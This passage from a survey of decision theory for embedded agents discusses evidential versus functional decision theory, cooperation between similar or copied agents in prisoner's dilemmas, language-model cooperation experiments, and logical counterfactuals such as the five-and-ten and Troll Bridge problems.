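In one of Wyeth's examples, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI plans its future actions rather than predicting them, so it would keep returning to those rooms with a plan to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it misbehaves there and stay away.

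The same uncertainty about its own future can hold the agent back unnecessarily. Suppose it wants to reach another island and swims very well, but could also let itself drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim. If the agent doubts that it would swim once in the water, it may never jump, and so never learn that it can trust itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents which plan only a fixed number of steps ahead can settle on policies that aren't best even by their own beliefs. They avoid the problem by having agents plan further ahead as time passes.

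Wyeth also finds that coupled beliefs matter less than one might expect. Given a reflective oracle, an agent with one set of beliefs about whole universes and an agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment assign probabilities to histories that differ by at most a constant factor. Either agent can therefore learn what the other assumes. But the constant may be large enough to affect an agent's choices for a long time. Even if both agents accurately predict what happens, they can disagree about what would follow an act they never perform, and those beliefs determine whether they cooperate with a copy.

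Wyeth has not yet studied games between copies, but suggests that such games would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle. He also intended to prove that the agent does nearly as well as an ideal planner if its beliefs about itself and its environment are nearly right, but has since marked that theorem as broken.

### Whether this supports evidential decision theory

Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal decision theory is right for an agent that models a system and intervenes in it from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe, so it cannot intervene from outside. On their view, a causal reasoner that ignores what its choice indicates about similar agents discards information, and so does worse against its twin.

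But the framework assumes the evidential rule. Meulemans and colleagues chose it because it allows new forms of cooperation and because current predictive models estimate conditional probabilities, not the effects of interventions. A causal reasoner with the same beliefs as the agent in the one-round example wouldn't treat its act as evidence about which universe it is in. It would put the probability that the other player cooperates at one half whatever it did itself, so it would defect even when *w* is 1.

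Accurate mutual prediction doesn't lead to cooperation by itself either. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that causal agents that share a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some such oracle. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs divided by 5 and cooperation as act 1, each agent chooses by querying the oracle about whether a certain program returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. That probability is 0.4 if the other player defects and 0.3 if they cooperate, so the oracle always answers "no" and both agents defect.

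Successful cooperation also does not show that the agents reasoned evidentially. In another example from Meulemans and colleagues, standard Bayesian agents give some weight to the hypothesis that their environment copies whatever they do. Two of these agents can settle into cooperation much as embedded agents do, but each wrongly believes that its own cooperation causes the other's. Since they no longer defect, they never discover the mistake. Meulemans and colleagues reply that a preference for simplicity justifies taking copies of the agent seriously, but that giving much weight to an environment that copies the agent's moves is harder to justify.

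False beliefs about similarity can also survive, and they aren't always harmful. If two unrelated agents each believe that the other will match their move, they both cooperate and get 3, and nothing they see contradicts the belief, though either could have got 5 by defecting alone. If two exact copies each believe that the other is independent, they both defect and get 1, and again they see no evidence of the error. In other cases, the error may show only after it has lowered the agent's payoff. With *w* at 0.9, an agent expects 2.85 from cooperating, but if its opponent is independent and cooperates half the time, it gets only 1.5 on average, when defecting would have brought 3. In a repeated game, the first mismatch would prove to a deterministic agent that the other player wasn't an exact copy, but in a one-shot game it learns this too late to change its move.

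Meulemans and colleagues also say that their framework captures some of the core intuitions of functional decision theory without defining what would follow if a fixed program had a different output. Their agent cooperates with its twin, but because it updates on everything it observes, it would refuse to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker once it was in town. It also has no built-in way to tell whether a link comes from shared reasoning or from something like the smoking lesion, since both couple its policy to its environment. The difficult cases for evidential decision theory are therefore still difficult for these agents.

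### Language models

Meulemans and colleagues compare their agents to foundation models, the large networks behind current language models, which can also predict both actions and observations. But an embedded agent updates exactly on a single unbroken history, while developers train foundation models by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes. Whether such training can approximate the ideal is an open problem, and the convergence theorems don't cover it. Meulemans and colleagues still suggest that agents built on the same foundation model might use their similarity to coordinate with little communication. Most of the models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment did cooperate with a player described as fully similar. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against an opponent described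 only as "another player". Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models all cooperated 69% to 72% of the time, but Google's ranged from 8% to 57%, so sharing a developer doesn't guarantee similar play. Even two models with the same overall rate might cooperate in different rounds.

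## How similar another procedure must be to count as yours

On the evidential view, similarity is a matter of degree. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an evidential agent cooperates if the probability that the other agent's move will match its own is above 5/7. On the logical view, the two moves must be subjunctively dependent, meaning that they depend on the same function. An exact copy with the same input meets this requirement. The FDT agent in *Cheating Death in Damascus* also cooperates with a twin that runs only "a close approximation" of its algorithm, which raises the question of how close the approximation must be.

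### Two approximations of one ideal

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, an online post, argues that even a very close approximation of your procedure does not count as yours. Real agents can't carry out FDT or UDT exactly, because the calculations are too long. Each has to take shortcuts, such as sampling a few possible outcomes instead of adding up all of them. Two agents will rarely take exactly the same shortcuts, so they compute different functions even if both are trying to follow the same theory.

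In a logical graph of this situation, the ideal theory has an arrow to each agent's approximation, and each approximation has an arrow to that agent's move. An FDT agent sets the output of the procedure it is running, which is its own approximation. No arrow leads from that approximation to the other agent's move, so the FDT agent treats that move as fixed and defects, as a causal reasoner would. An evidential reasoner can treat each agent's move as evidence about the other's even without such an arrow, because the two approximations have a common source.

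Suppose each agent does what the ideal theory recommends with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. Neither knows what the ideal recommends, and both think cooperation and defection equally likely. The agents match if both follow the ideal or both depart from it, so the match probability is

*m* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If *a* is 0.9, *m* is 0.82, and the two rules give these values:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
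|---|---|---|
| Evidential rule | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| Logical rule | 1.5 | 3 |

Under the logical rule, the other agent's probability of cooperating stays at one half whatever the agent does, so the agent defects. The evidential reasoner cooperates when *m* is above 5/7, which requires the accuracy *a* to be above about 0.83, so it also defects at an accuracy of 0.8.

The post therefore recommends a version of UDT that conditions on its own output instead of intervening on it. *Operationalizing FDT* left open whether an agent should cut the arrows leading into the node for its output. In this case the arrow from the ideal theory is part of the agent's only link to its twin, so cutting it makes the agent defect.

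However, the evidential reasoner cooperates here only because it is unsure what the ideal recommends. Suppose both agents are 99% sure that the ideal recommends cooperation, and *a* is still 0.9. The other agent then cooperates with probability of about 0.90 if you cooperate and 0.83 if you defect. Cooperating has an expected value of 2.70 and defecting 4.33, so the evidential reasoner defects. At this accuracy, it cooperates only while its probability that the ideal recommends cooperation is between about 0.09 and 0.85. The post allows for this by assuming that nothing the agents know "screens off" the correlation, but an agent that understands its own theory well may know something that does. As with Jeffrey's argument about noticing an inclination, the result depends on the errors being private to each agent.

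### Ways to restore the link

The argument applies when two agents approximate the same theory, but not when one approximates the other. If a predictor models you imperfectly, its forecast still depends on your procedure, so an FDT agent takes one box. If the predictor is only a good psychologist who knows which theory you are trying to follow, its forecast depends on that theory rather than on your version of it, so the FDT agent may take both boxes.

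One reply is that two agents that both approximate a theory may still compute the easy cases exactly. They could then share a procedure for simple problems, such as a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, even if they differ on hard ones. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* answers that the agents would also have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place. It treats a procedure as one large table of situations and recommended acts, so two tables that differ in a single line are different procedures. An agent with more computing power would solve more problems exactly, and so would draw the line elsewhere. The reply also covers only easy problems, and the problems that matter most are seldom easy.

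The part of this answer that separates easy problems from hard ones depends on treating the whole table as one node. The formula in *Functional Decision Theory* sets the procedure's output on one input only, so disagreement about other problems need not matter. But that input includes the agent's probabilities and its graph of what depends on what, and these are rarely identical for two agents. Even a small difference in payoffs puts the players in different situations. They can sometimes get around this by choosing a policy for both positions, such as "cooperate as player 1 and cooperate as player 2", before considering which position they are in. A commenter objects that the post takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously. Agents add these nodes to get a practical model of what happens when they decide, and different agents can reasonably draw them in different places.

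Shared conventions for taking shortcuts could also help. Suppose that with probability *s* both agents use the same method and make the same errors, and otherwise their errors are independent. If *a* is 0.75, the match probability without a convention is only 0.625. With *s* at 0.3 it rises to about 0.74, which is enough for the evidential reasoner to cooperate. The FDT agent cooperates only if *s* is above 3/7, because it gives no weight to matches that arise when the methods differ. The post describes such a high value as unrealistic, since there are countless ways to approximate a theory and even a slight difference means the methods no longer count as the same. Agents with unequal resources have a further reason to use different methods, because the stronger one would lose some accuracy by adopting the weaker one's.

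A more ambitious reply is that each agent should act as if it were choosing the output of the ideal theory. The other agent approximates that theory, so its choice depends on the theory's output and matches it with probability *a*. Suppose the first agent carries out whatever it decides the ideal would recommend. When *a* is 0.9, a recommendation to cooperate then has an expected value of 2.7, and a recommendation to defect has an expected value of 1.4. Cooperation is better whenever *a* is above 5/7. This threshold is lower than the evidential rule's because only the other agent's errors now count.

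The post gives two reasons to doubt that this works. An agent that only pretends to set the ideal agent's output has no reason not to defect. Even if the influence is real, two agents that both reason this way may end up defecting. Each imagines that it is the ideal agent facing an approximator, and expects the approximator to imagine a game between two ideal agents and cooperate. The imagined ideal agent can then defect and get 5, but since both players reason this way, both get 1. The argument depends on the ideal agent having separate outputs against another ideal agent and against an approximator. A policy that covers both roles would restore cooperation, but both players would have to adopt it, and they might have to ignore how well they can actually reason.

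Evidential reasoners may still fail to cooperate. Two developers might give their systems slightly different starting principles and let them improve on their own, and the systems might end up with little in common. The post's conclusion also depends on the assumption that a reasonable theory should cooperate with a similar opponent. The post argues that the evidential version of UDT does so more reliably.

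### Which algorithm am I?

Matches become more common if only part of an agent has to match. Soares distinguishes a person from the decision algorithm the person uses, in a reply to Carlsmith's essay about controlling what a distant copy writes on its whiteboard. Only a duplicate of your whole mind would draw the same picture as you, but another agent could make the same move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if it shared just the part of you that makes such decisions. Soares imagines a predictor who has no idea what you would draw but can easily tell whether you would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

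Soares therefore denies that he personally controls what such a predictor did in the past. Suppose you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331, and bet on the answer. Later, someone else checks whether 1,331 is prime, and tries dividing it by 7 along the way. It would be odd to say that this person's longer calculation caused your bet, even though the calculations share a step. Soares regards himself as a longer calculation than the algorithm the predictor read. That algorithm controls both what is in the box and what Soares does.

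He applies the same idea to two people playing a stag hunt, a game in which both do best by hunting a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both recognise the game and do the same short calculation, which determines both their moves, although neither controls the other. If they had to draw identical pictures that would make a child laugh, they would probably fail, because the drawings would depend on everything that makes them different people.

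Carlsmith identifies with his whole self, and asked Soares whether he didn't control his algorithm's output. Soares replied that he can't make his algorithm take both boxes, since it picks whatever is best and he can't make taking both the better choice. But he granted that someone still torn between theories brings much more of their personality to the decision, so the person and the algorithm are nearly the same. Such a person probably has fewer counterparts, since another agent would have to share more of their quirks to decide the same way. Carlsmith thought much of the disagreement about who controls what was about how best to talk about it.

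Soares's view still leaves open how much of a player's reasoning counts as the algorithm. Two players may both know that 3 is better than 1 but use different methods to decide whether the other's move depends on the same comparison. If only one concludes that it does, that player cooperates and the other defects.

A commenter who replied to Soares would count a calculation as a shared procedure if it uses only what the agents commonly know about each other, meaning what each knows, knows that the other knows, and so on. The commenter calls this calculation an adjudicator, and the agents can let it influence what they do. Suppose two players commonly know the payoffs and that each will follow the adjudicator's recommendation. The adjudicator compares the payoff of 3 each for mutual cooperation with 1 each for mutual defection, and recommends cooperation. The players can differ in every other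 respect, because the adjudicator uses nothing that only one of them knows.

Under this proposal, agents build a common procedure instead of hoping that they already have one, and a different group of agents would build a different one. The proposal avoids the brittleness problem as long as the agents can specify the adjudicator exactly. But it requires common knowledge that they will all follow the recommendation, which distant agents may not have.

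### Whether there is a fact about which function a system computes

Soares and the commenter both assume that one can say which algorithm a system is running. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no fact about this apart from how people interpret the system. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. The same physical foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer if the sign means "negative" there, but computes the same function as the ordinary one, in different notation, if the sign means "positive".

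MacAskill concludes that FDT's advice is indeterminate even when a predictor simulates you. You should take one box if the simulation is running your algorithm and both if it is running a different one, but which algorithm it is running depends on how you interpret its outputs. Defining computation in physical terms may not help, since most definitions map physical states onto computational ones, and a single system may fit many mappings. For example, part of the US economy might happen to map onto your decision procedure. Under FDT, you would then have to consider how the economy would change if your procedure had a different output, even though that change has nothing to do with the boxes.

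One reply is that an agent only needs to know how to translate between outputs, not which function a system "really" computes. If the ordinary calculator shows 7,336, you can expect the foreign one to show −7,336. Suppose your twin's program is written in a language just like yours, except that upper-case and lower-case letters have swapped roles. If you can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, you can infer that your twin will do whatever you do. A mapping onto the economy doesn't allow such an inference if nobody can write it down without already knowing what both the economy and your procedure will do.

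Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, agrees that a satisfactory account must not link your choice to the economy. But he thinks we need facts about computation for other reasons. For example, it seems to him that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations take place in it. He also suggests that the dependence of one output on another could be partly subjective, as prior probabilities are for a Bayesian.

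MacAskill has a related objection about weak predictors. Suppose a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It has no model of your algorithm, so FDT apparently treats its forecast as a correlation to ignore, like the one in the smoking lesion problem, and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people resemble this one, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which motivated the theory. He then imagines a series of cases in which the process behind the forecast gradually becomes more like a simulation of you. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

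Demski is not sure that one should take one box against such weak predictors. He also suggests that dependence can be partial. Suppose a tenth of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and the tale helps explain why you take both boxes. If your procedure had a different output, those Scots might choose differently too, but they could be too few to change the forecast. As for the sudden switch, he points out that any theory that maximises expected value changes its advice when one option's value overtakes another's.

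A calculation supports his last point. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast depends on your procedure's output, and suppose that otherwise the contents of the box are fixed. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000*p* − $1,000 more than taking both. This difference grows smoothly with *p*, and taking one box becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds 0.001. A tiny physical change therefore changes which option is better only if the two were already almost equal in value.

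But if there is no fact about whether the predictor runs your algorithm, it is unclear what *p* is the probability of. The agent could count anything that helps it predict the forecast from its own output. Nationality and the lesion would then count, and the logical view would recommend the same choices as an updateless version of the evidential view. To remain distinct, the logical view needs a test that includes near-copies but excludes mere correlations, which Yudkowsky and Soares haven't provided.

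### The same game with different labels

A change of labels can matter a great deal to two copies playing a game, though it makes no difference to someone comparing two calculators. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes two games in which each player chooses heads or tails. In the first, both players get 1 point if they choose the same side. In the second, both get 1 point if they choose different sides. In either game, they get nothing otherwise.

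If you play the first game with an exact copy that has the same input, you can win by picking heads for any reason, such as its coming first in the alphabet, because your copy will pick heads for the same reason. In the second game, any definite choice loses because your copy makes the same one. The best you can do is toss a coin, which earns you half a point on average, and even that fails if your copy's coin always lands the same way as yours.

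| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies that choose without randomising | 1 | 0 |
| Two copies with independent coins | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two copies whose coins always agree | 1 | 0 |

Yet the second game is the first with one player's "heads" and "tails" labels swapped, and the payoffs are otherwise identical. Classical game theory treats games that differ only in their labels as the same game. Superrational players can't, because copies choose the same label, and matching labels lead to different outcomes in the two games. The post's author thinks the reasoning is correct in both games, and concludes that no theory of rationality could remove the difference.

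The example shows that to predict what a copy will do, you need to know which features of the situation the shared procedure responds to, not just that the game's payoffs are symmetric. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons, and the left button means "cooperate" for you but "defect" for your copy. If the procedure picks an act by its payoffs, you will both cooperate or both defect. If it picks a button by its position, your copy will do the opposite of what you do. A procedure can choose by payoffs alone in the prisoner's dilemma because they distinguish the two acts. They don't in the penny games, so a procedure that doesn't randomise must use the labels.

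One commenter replied that the copies could win the second game if they could see player numbers, as in Dai's problem with numbered copies. The author answered that twins who see different numbers needn't make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma either. So a difference that helps copies take separate roles also weakens the guarantee that they will act alike.

Outside signals can serve the same purpose. The commenter compares the second game to two drivers meeting at a crossroads, where a traffic light shows green to one and red to the other. Another commenter, who works on distributed computing, says that field treats getting identical processes to agree and getting them to take different roles as separate problems. If the players have independent coins and can communicate, each can toss ten times, read the results as a binary number and send it to the other. The player with the lower number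 then takes heads. They will tie once in 1,024 attempts on average. Perfect copies with no independent source of randomness gain nothing from communicating, because each already knows what message it will receive.

### Settling a disagreement about a correlation

People who agree on a decision theory can still disagree about how strongly two agents' choices are correlated. Suppose Alice and Bob want the same things and must decide together whether to help a distant agent, hoping it will help them too. Alice thinks the agent will help with probability 0.9 if they help and 0.3 if they don't. Bob puts these probabilities at 0.5 and 0.45. If helping costs 10 units and the distant agent's help is worth 40, Alice expects a net gain of 0.6 × 40 − 10 = 14 from helping, and Bob expects a net loss of 8.

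Alice and Bob can't settle this disagreement by waiting to see what happens. They disagree about the difference between two probabilities, and because they will either help or not, the outcome can test at most one of each person's two. They could look for another plan whose value they agree on, or average their estimates. Averaging gives an expected gain of 3, so they would help, but it ignores who has the better reasons.

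Alice and Bob could learn more by comparing how they reached their estimates. Nobody has a general formula for how much to infer about one complicated program's output from another's. People rely on rules of thumb that have worked before, and they can use the same rules to make checkable predictions, such as whether a mathematical conjecture will turn out to be true. Alice and Bob could test their rules on many such questions and give more weight to the rules that do better.

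Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, can model how two reasoners, Alice and Bob, might combine their strategies. It works like a market whose prices are the probabilities. Many simple strategies place bets, and those that bet well gain influence over the prices. Alice and Bob could each run a market and then combine the most successful strategies, or they could put all the strategies into one market from the start, along with everything either of them has observed. The second option takes more computation but shows how the strategies perform against one another.

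Both options rely on rules that predict well elsewhere also working for the distant agent. But rules that predict equally well can still disagree about acts that nobody performs, as with Wyeth's agents, and such a disagreement can do lasting damage. Suppose Alice and Bob are now opponents, and Alice considers committing herself to cooperate. She doesn't, because her rules predict that Bob would react badly, when he would have cooperated in return. Both end up worse off, but nothing that happened contradicts either one's predictions, so they may do the same next time. Acting at random now and then could expose the mistake, though it could also disrupt successful cooperation.

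Agents you can run are easier to study, because you can count how often their choices match yours. Suppose a machine copies you but destroys a random 0.001% of each copy's neurons. You make 100 copies and give them the same prisoner's dilemma you face. If you cooperate and 97 of them do too, the chance of a match if you cooperate is about 0.97. Cooperating was the better choice only if the chance of a match if you defected was above about 0.52, and the experiment can't measure that chance because you didn't defect. You could study people who did defect and damaged copies of them, but you would then have to decide which of those people are enough like you.

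If the players disagree about how similar they are, their disagreement affects the correlation between their choices. Suppose Alice thinks she and Bob will match with probability 0.9 and Bob thinks the probability is 0.6. Both follow the evidential rule, so Alice cooperates and gets nothing, while Bob defects and gets 5. Two players who follow this rule will both cooperate only if each believes that they are sufficiently alike. If Alice hears Bob's estimate before she chooses, she can work out that he will defect, and she will defect too.

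## Whether it makes sense to ask what your procedure would have output instead

The logical view has a further difficulty, even when two agents are exact copies and so clearly run the same procedure. It tells an agent to compare what would happen if its procedure returned "cooperate" or "defect". But a deterministic procedure returns only one of these on a given input, and which one it returns is a mathematical fact. Supposing that it returns the other is like supposing that 6,288 plus 1,048 is 3,159.

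### Suppositions that can't be true

A causal reasoner supposes only that its body does something different, perhaps through a small violation of the laws of nature, and keeps arithmetic fixed. An evidential reasoner asks what it would expect on learning that it had cooperated, which makes sense as long as it doesn't yet know what it will do. An FDT agent has to suppose that the function it computes has a different value. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a full theory of such suppositions as FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a full specification of FDT requires that theory, though the classic problems don't.

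Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. One kind is the logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different result. On the standard account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A holds in no possible world, no world can make the conditional false, so it is true whatever B is. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which presumably could not have been fish. On the standard account, it is true both that whales would behave differently if they were fish and that they would behave just as they do now. By the same rule, if your procedure doesn't return "defect", it is true both that you would get 1 point if it did and that you would get a million.

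FDT therefore needs some counterpossibles to be false. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that mathematics already contains false counterpossibles. No program can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid, and no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If the first problem were solvable, the second would be too, but it is false that all truths of arithmetic would then be decidable. Mathematicians can tell which of these claims is true because they have a precise theory of what one could compute with a device that solved the first problem. Nobody has a comparable theory of what else would change if a particular program returned a different value.

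### The five-and-ten problem

The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent can go wrong without such a theory. The agent may take $5 or $10, wants as much money as possible, and knows its own source code. To compare the two acts, it looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) about what follows from each. It begins by searching for a proof of this sentence, S:

"If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

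The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of S, and otherwise takes the $10. If there is no limit on the length of the proofs, it takes the $5.

1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. The agent then finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, as any implication with a false first part is.
5. Therefore, if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, because it can express what the agent's code does.
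6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The proof is correct. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true because the agent never takes the $10. The agent errs by treating this statement as information about what would happen if it took the $10. Its choice also depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it had first looked for a proof that the $10 was better, the same kind of argument would have led it to take the $10.

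*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* compares the agent to someone who decides to harm themselves if they can prove that they will, and to drink coffee otherwise. By Löb's theorem, this person harms themselves. The agent's rule similarly amounts to taking the $5 if it can prove that it will, even though a proof that you will do something is no reason to do it. Checking the proof more carefully wouldn't help. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that correctly verifies a proof from a malicious source and is still misled.

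A common remedy is the "chicken rule": if an agent proves that it won't take an act, it immediately takes that act. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent knows that taking the $10 gets it $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 gets it nothing, it could conclude that it won't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make it take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. So as long as PA proves only truths, the agent can't find a proof that taking the $10 gets it nothing.

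### Troll Bridge

Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which the agent's reasoning still goes wrong. An agent can cross a bridge or stay, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the reason counts as bad if PA, the system the agent reasons in, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying is worth 0. The agent takes the act for which it can prove the highest payoff.

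1. Suppose that PA proves "if I cross, I get −10".
2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. It must then also have proved that crossing brings a better payoff.
3. PA has now proved two incompatible payoffs for an act that the agent performs, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves "if I cross, I get −10", that statement is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it.
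6. PA also proves that staying brings 0, so the agent stays.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. The agent reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross. PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe.

In a second version, the agent also makes a bad choice by refusing to cross. It weighs outcomes by their probabilities, gives probability zero to anything it can refute, and follows the chicken rule, which requires it to cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. The agent proves in a similar way that crossing would lead to an explosion, however little harm the explosion would do. If the loss from being blown up were only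 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile unless the chance of an explosion exceeded 99.99999%, but the agent treats the explosion as certain.

Experience may not correct the agent. Demski considers an agent that uses logical induction, sometimes crosses at random, and faces a troll that also punishes random crossings. The agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops.

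One commenter thinks the reasoning in the first version is sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the agent should expect an explosion. Demski replies that you can't call a chess move insane until you have worked out its consequences without assuming that you are insane. Otherwise, you might avoid a good move because it looks insane, even though it looks that way only because you avoid it. The commenter doubts that this could happen in chess, and Demski agrees that such cases may be rare. He is testing whether theories of counterfactuals are right, and one possible conclusion is that Troll Bridge is too hard.

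Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, an internal fault makes an act more likely and also causes harm, and the agent avoids the act because it would be a sign of the fault. The agent does this because it judges an act by adding it to what it knows and working out what follows, as an evidential reasoner does. Eisenstat therefore presented Troll Bridge as a reason to judge acts by a separate causal or logical notion of what would happen. An agent with such a notion can believe that crossing would be safe even if it has proved "if I cross, I get −10". It might then cross without PA being inconsistent, so the argument fails at step 2.

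In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that a bookmaker could sell an agent a set of bets guaranteed to lose money if its estimate of what an act would bring (its counterfactual estimate) differs from what it expects on learning that it has performed the act (its evidential estimate). Demski wants the two estimates to agree in every real situation, without the agent calculating one from the other. In Troll Bridge, both estimates for crossing would be 10. Under the supposition that PA proves "if I cross, I get −10", the evidential estimate falls to −10, but the counterfactual estimate can stay at 10. The agent then still crosses, and the bridge holds. Löb's theorem therefore no longer applies, and neither estimate falls in reality. Demski hasn't constructed an agent whose estimates reliably behave this way, and his example assumes that they do.

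Proof length is another possible way to identify real consequences. Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that a statement is a real consequence of a false supposition if you can derive it from the supposition by a proof much shorter than any refutation of the supposition. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against this conjecture using an earlier, more abstract version of Troll Bridge.

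### Kocurek on which agents need impossible suppositions

Kocurek, who favours the causal view, argues that most agents can follow FDT without supposing anything impossible. "My procedure" can refer to the particular function the agent actually runs, which couldn't have had a different output. But it can also refer to whatever procedure the agent has, just as "the tallest person in the room" refers to whoever that happens to be. "My procedure returns 'defect'" is then possible, since the agent could have had a different procedure. Schwarz had already asked why FDT agents don't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem".

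An agent has to suppose something impossible only if it is certain which function it runs and holds this fixed while imagining a different output. Most people don't know which function describes how they decide. Kocurek's exceptions are someone who has found out through years of therapy or brain scans, a decision theorist who is certain of following a particular theory, and an artificial agent that can read its own source code. FDT was developed with artificial agents in mind.

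Kocurek thinks the possible reading is arguably enough to produce FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion case and Death in Damascus. With twins, however, it matters how they came to be alike. Suppose that your procedure actually cooperates, and compare three ways of imagining that you defect:

| What you imagine | A twin copied from you | A twin whose designers independently wrote the same code |
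|---|---|---|
| Your machine makes an error | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| You had different code from the start | Defects | Cooperates |
| The function has a different value | Defects | Defects |

Only the last supposition is impossible, and it is also the only one that gives you a reason to cooperate with the independently written twin. So if FDT avoids impossible suppositions, it loses one of the cases that distinguish it from Barnett's policy-based causal theory.

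Kocurek discusses several accounts of impossible suppositions for agents that do need them. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them by similarity to ours. Others put mathematical facts into causal graphs, as FDT does. A third group, which includes Kocurek's own work, treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean.

Supposing that A and not-A are both true seems to give each a probability of 1, although their probabilities should sum to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent's "not" may change its meaning within the supposition while the theorist's "not" keeps its usual meaning, so the theorist's probabilities for A and not-A still sum to 1.

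The agent works out what would follow from an impossible supposition by looking for reinterpretations that make it true and checking what else they make true. For example, it could suppose that 6,288 + 1,048 is 3,159 by letting the plus sign stand for an operation that gives this result. But one such operation differs from addition only for this pair of numbers, while another differs for many pairs. Kocurek says that context determines which reinterpretations are reasonable, and admits that this leaves part of the problem unsolved. An artificial agent might learn which reinterpretations work best, though Kocurek would prefer a general account.

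### Taylor's argument that the problem is ill-posed

Jessica Taylor thinks that no account of these suppositions can succeed. Writing as jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, she assumes a consistent mathematical theory T, such as PA, that can prove every true statement that a program halts on a given input or returns a given result. She defines a computational logical counterfactual as a supposition of one of these kinds:

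- A program halts on an input, when in fact it never does.
- A program never halts on an input, when in fact it does.
- A program returns one result, when in fact it returns another.
- Some other statement is true that implies one of the above, both obviously and provably in T.

FDT needs the third kind of counterfactual whenever it evaluates an act that a deterministic agent won't choose. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Taylor argues that it is also philosophical, and that the problem is difficult, impossible or ill-posed. She thinks it is ill-posed because there are no such counterfactuals for a theory to describe. Since FDT needs them, she concludes that nobody can define it adequately. She directs this criticism at the formula in *Functional Decision Theory*, not at timeless decision theory, UDT or logical versions of EDT.

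Her definition shows the difficulty. If a program returns "cooperate", T proves that it does, so adding the supposition that it returns "defect" makes T inconsistent, and anything follows from an inconsistent theory. To get a useful answer, one has to give up part of T or stop reasoning before reaching the contradiction. Neither the program nor T determines which part to give up or when to stop. Taylor's earlier post, *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, makes the similar point that one can reason only so far about an imagined, logically incoherent world before running into a contradiction.

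Some such questions may still be meaningful, since Jenny's examples also begin with impossible suppositions and have definite answers. But those answers come from the theory of computability, and FDT has no comparable theory. Until someone finds one, FDT's advice depends partly on the judgement of whoever draws the graph.

### Replies that avoid the impossible supposition

One reply is that an agent can condition on its procedure's output while still uncertain what that output will be. Taylor calls a version of this "counterfactual nonrealism" in an earlier post. In her replies to comments there, she uses an example to distinguish conditionals from counterfactuals. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is plainly true, but it is much less clear that someone else would have killed Kennedy if Oswald hadn't. An agent facing its exact copy needs only the conditional. It can prove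 that both programs return the same output before it knows what that output is, so it expects 3 points if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect". But the agent must remain uncertain about its own output, which probably requires something like the chicken rule. Taylor accepts that Troll Bridge is then a problem.

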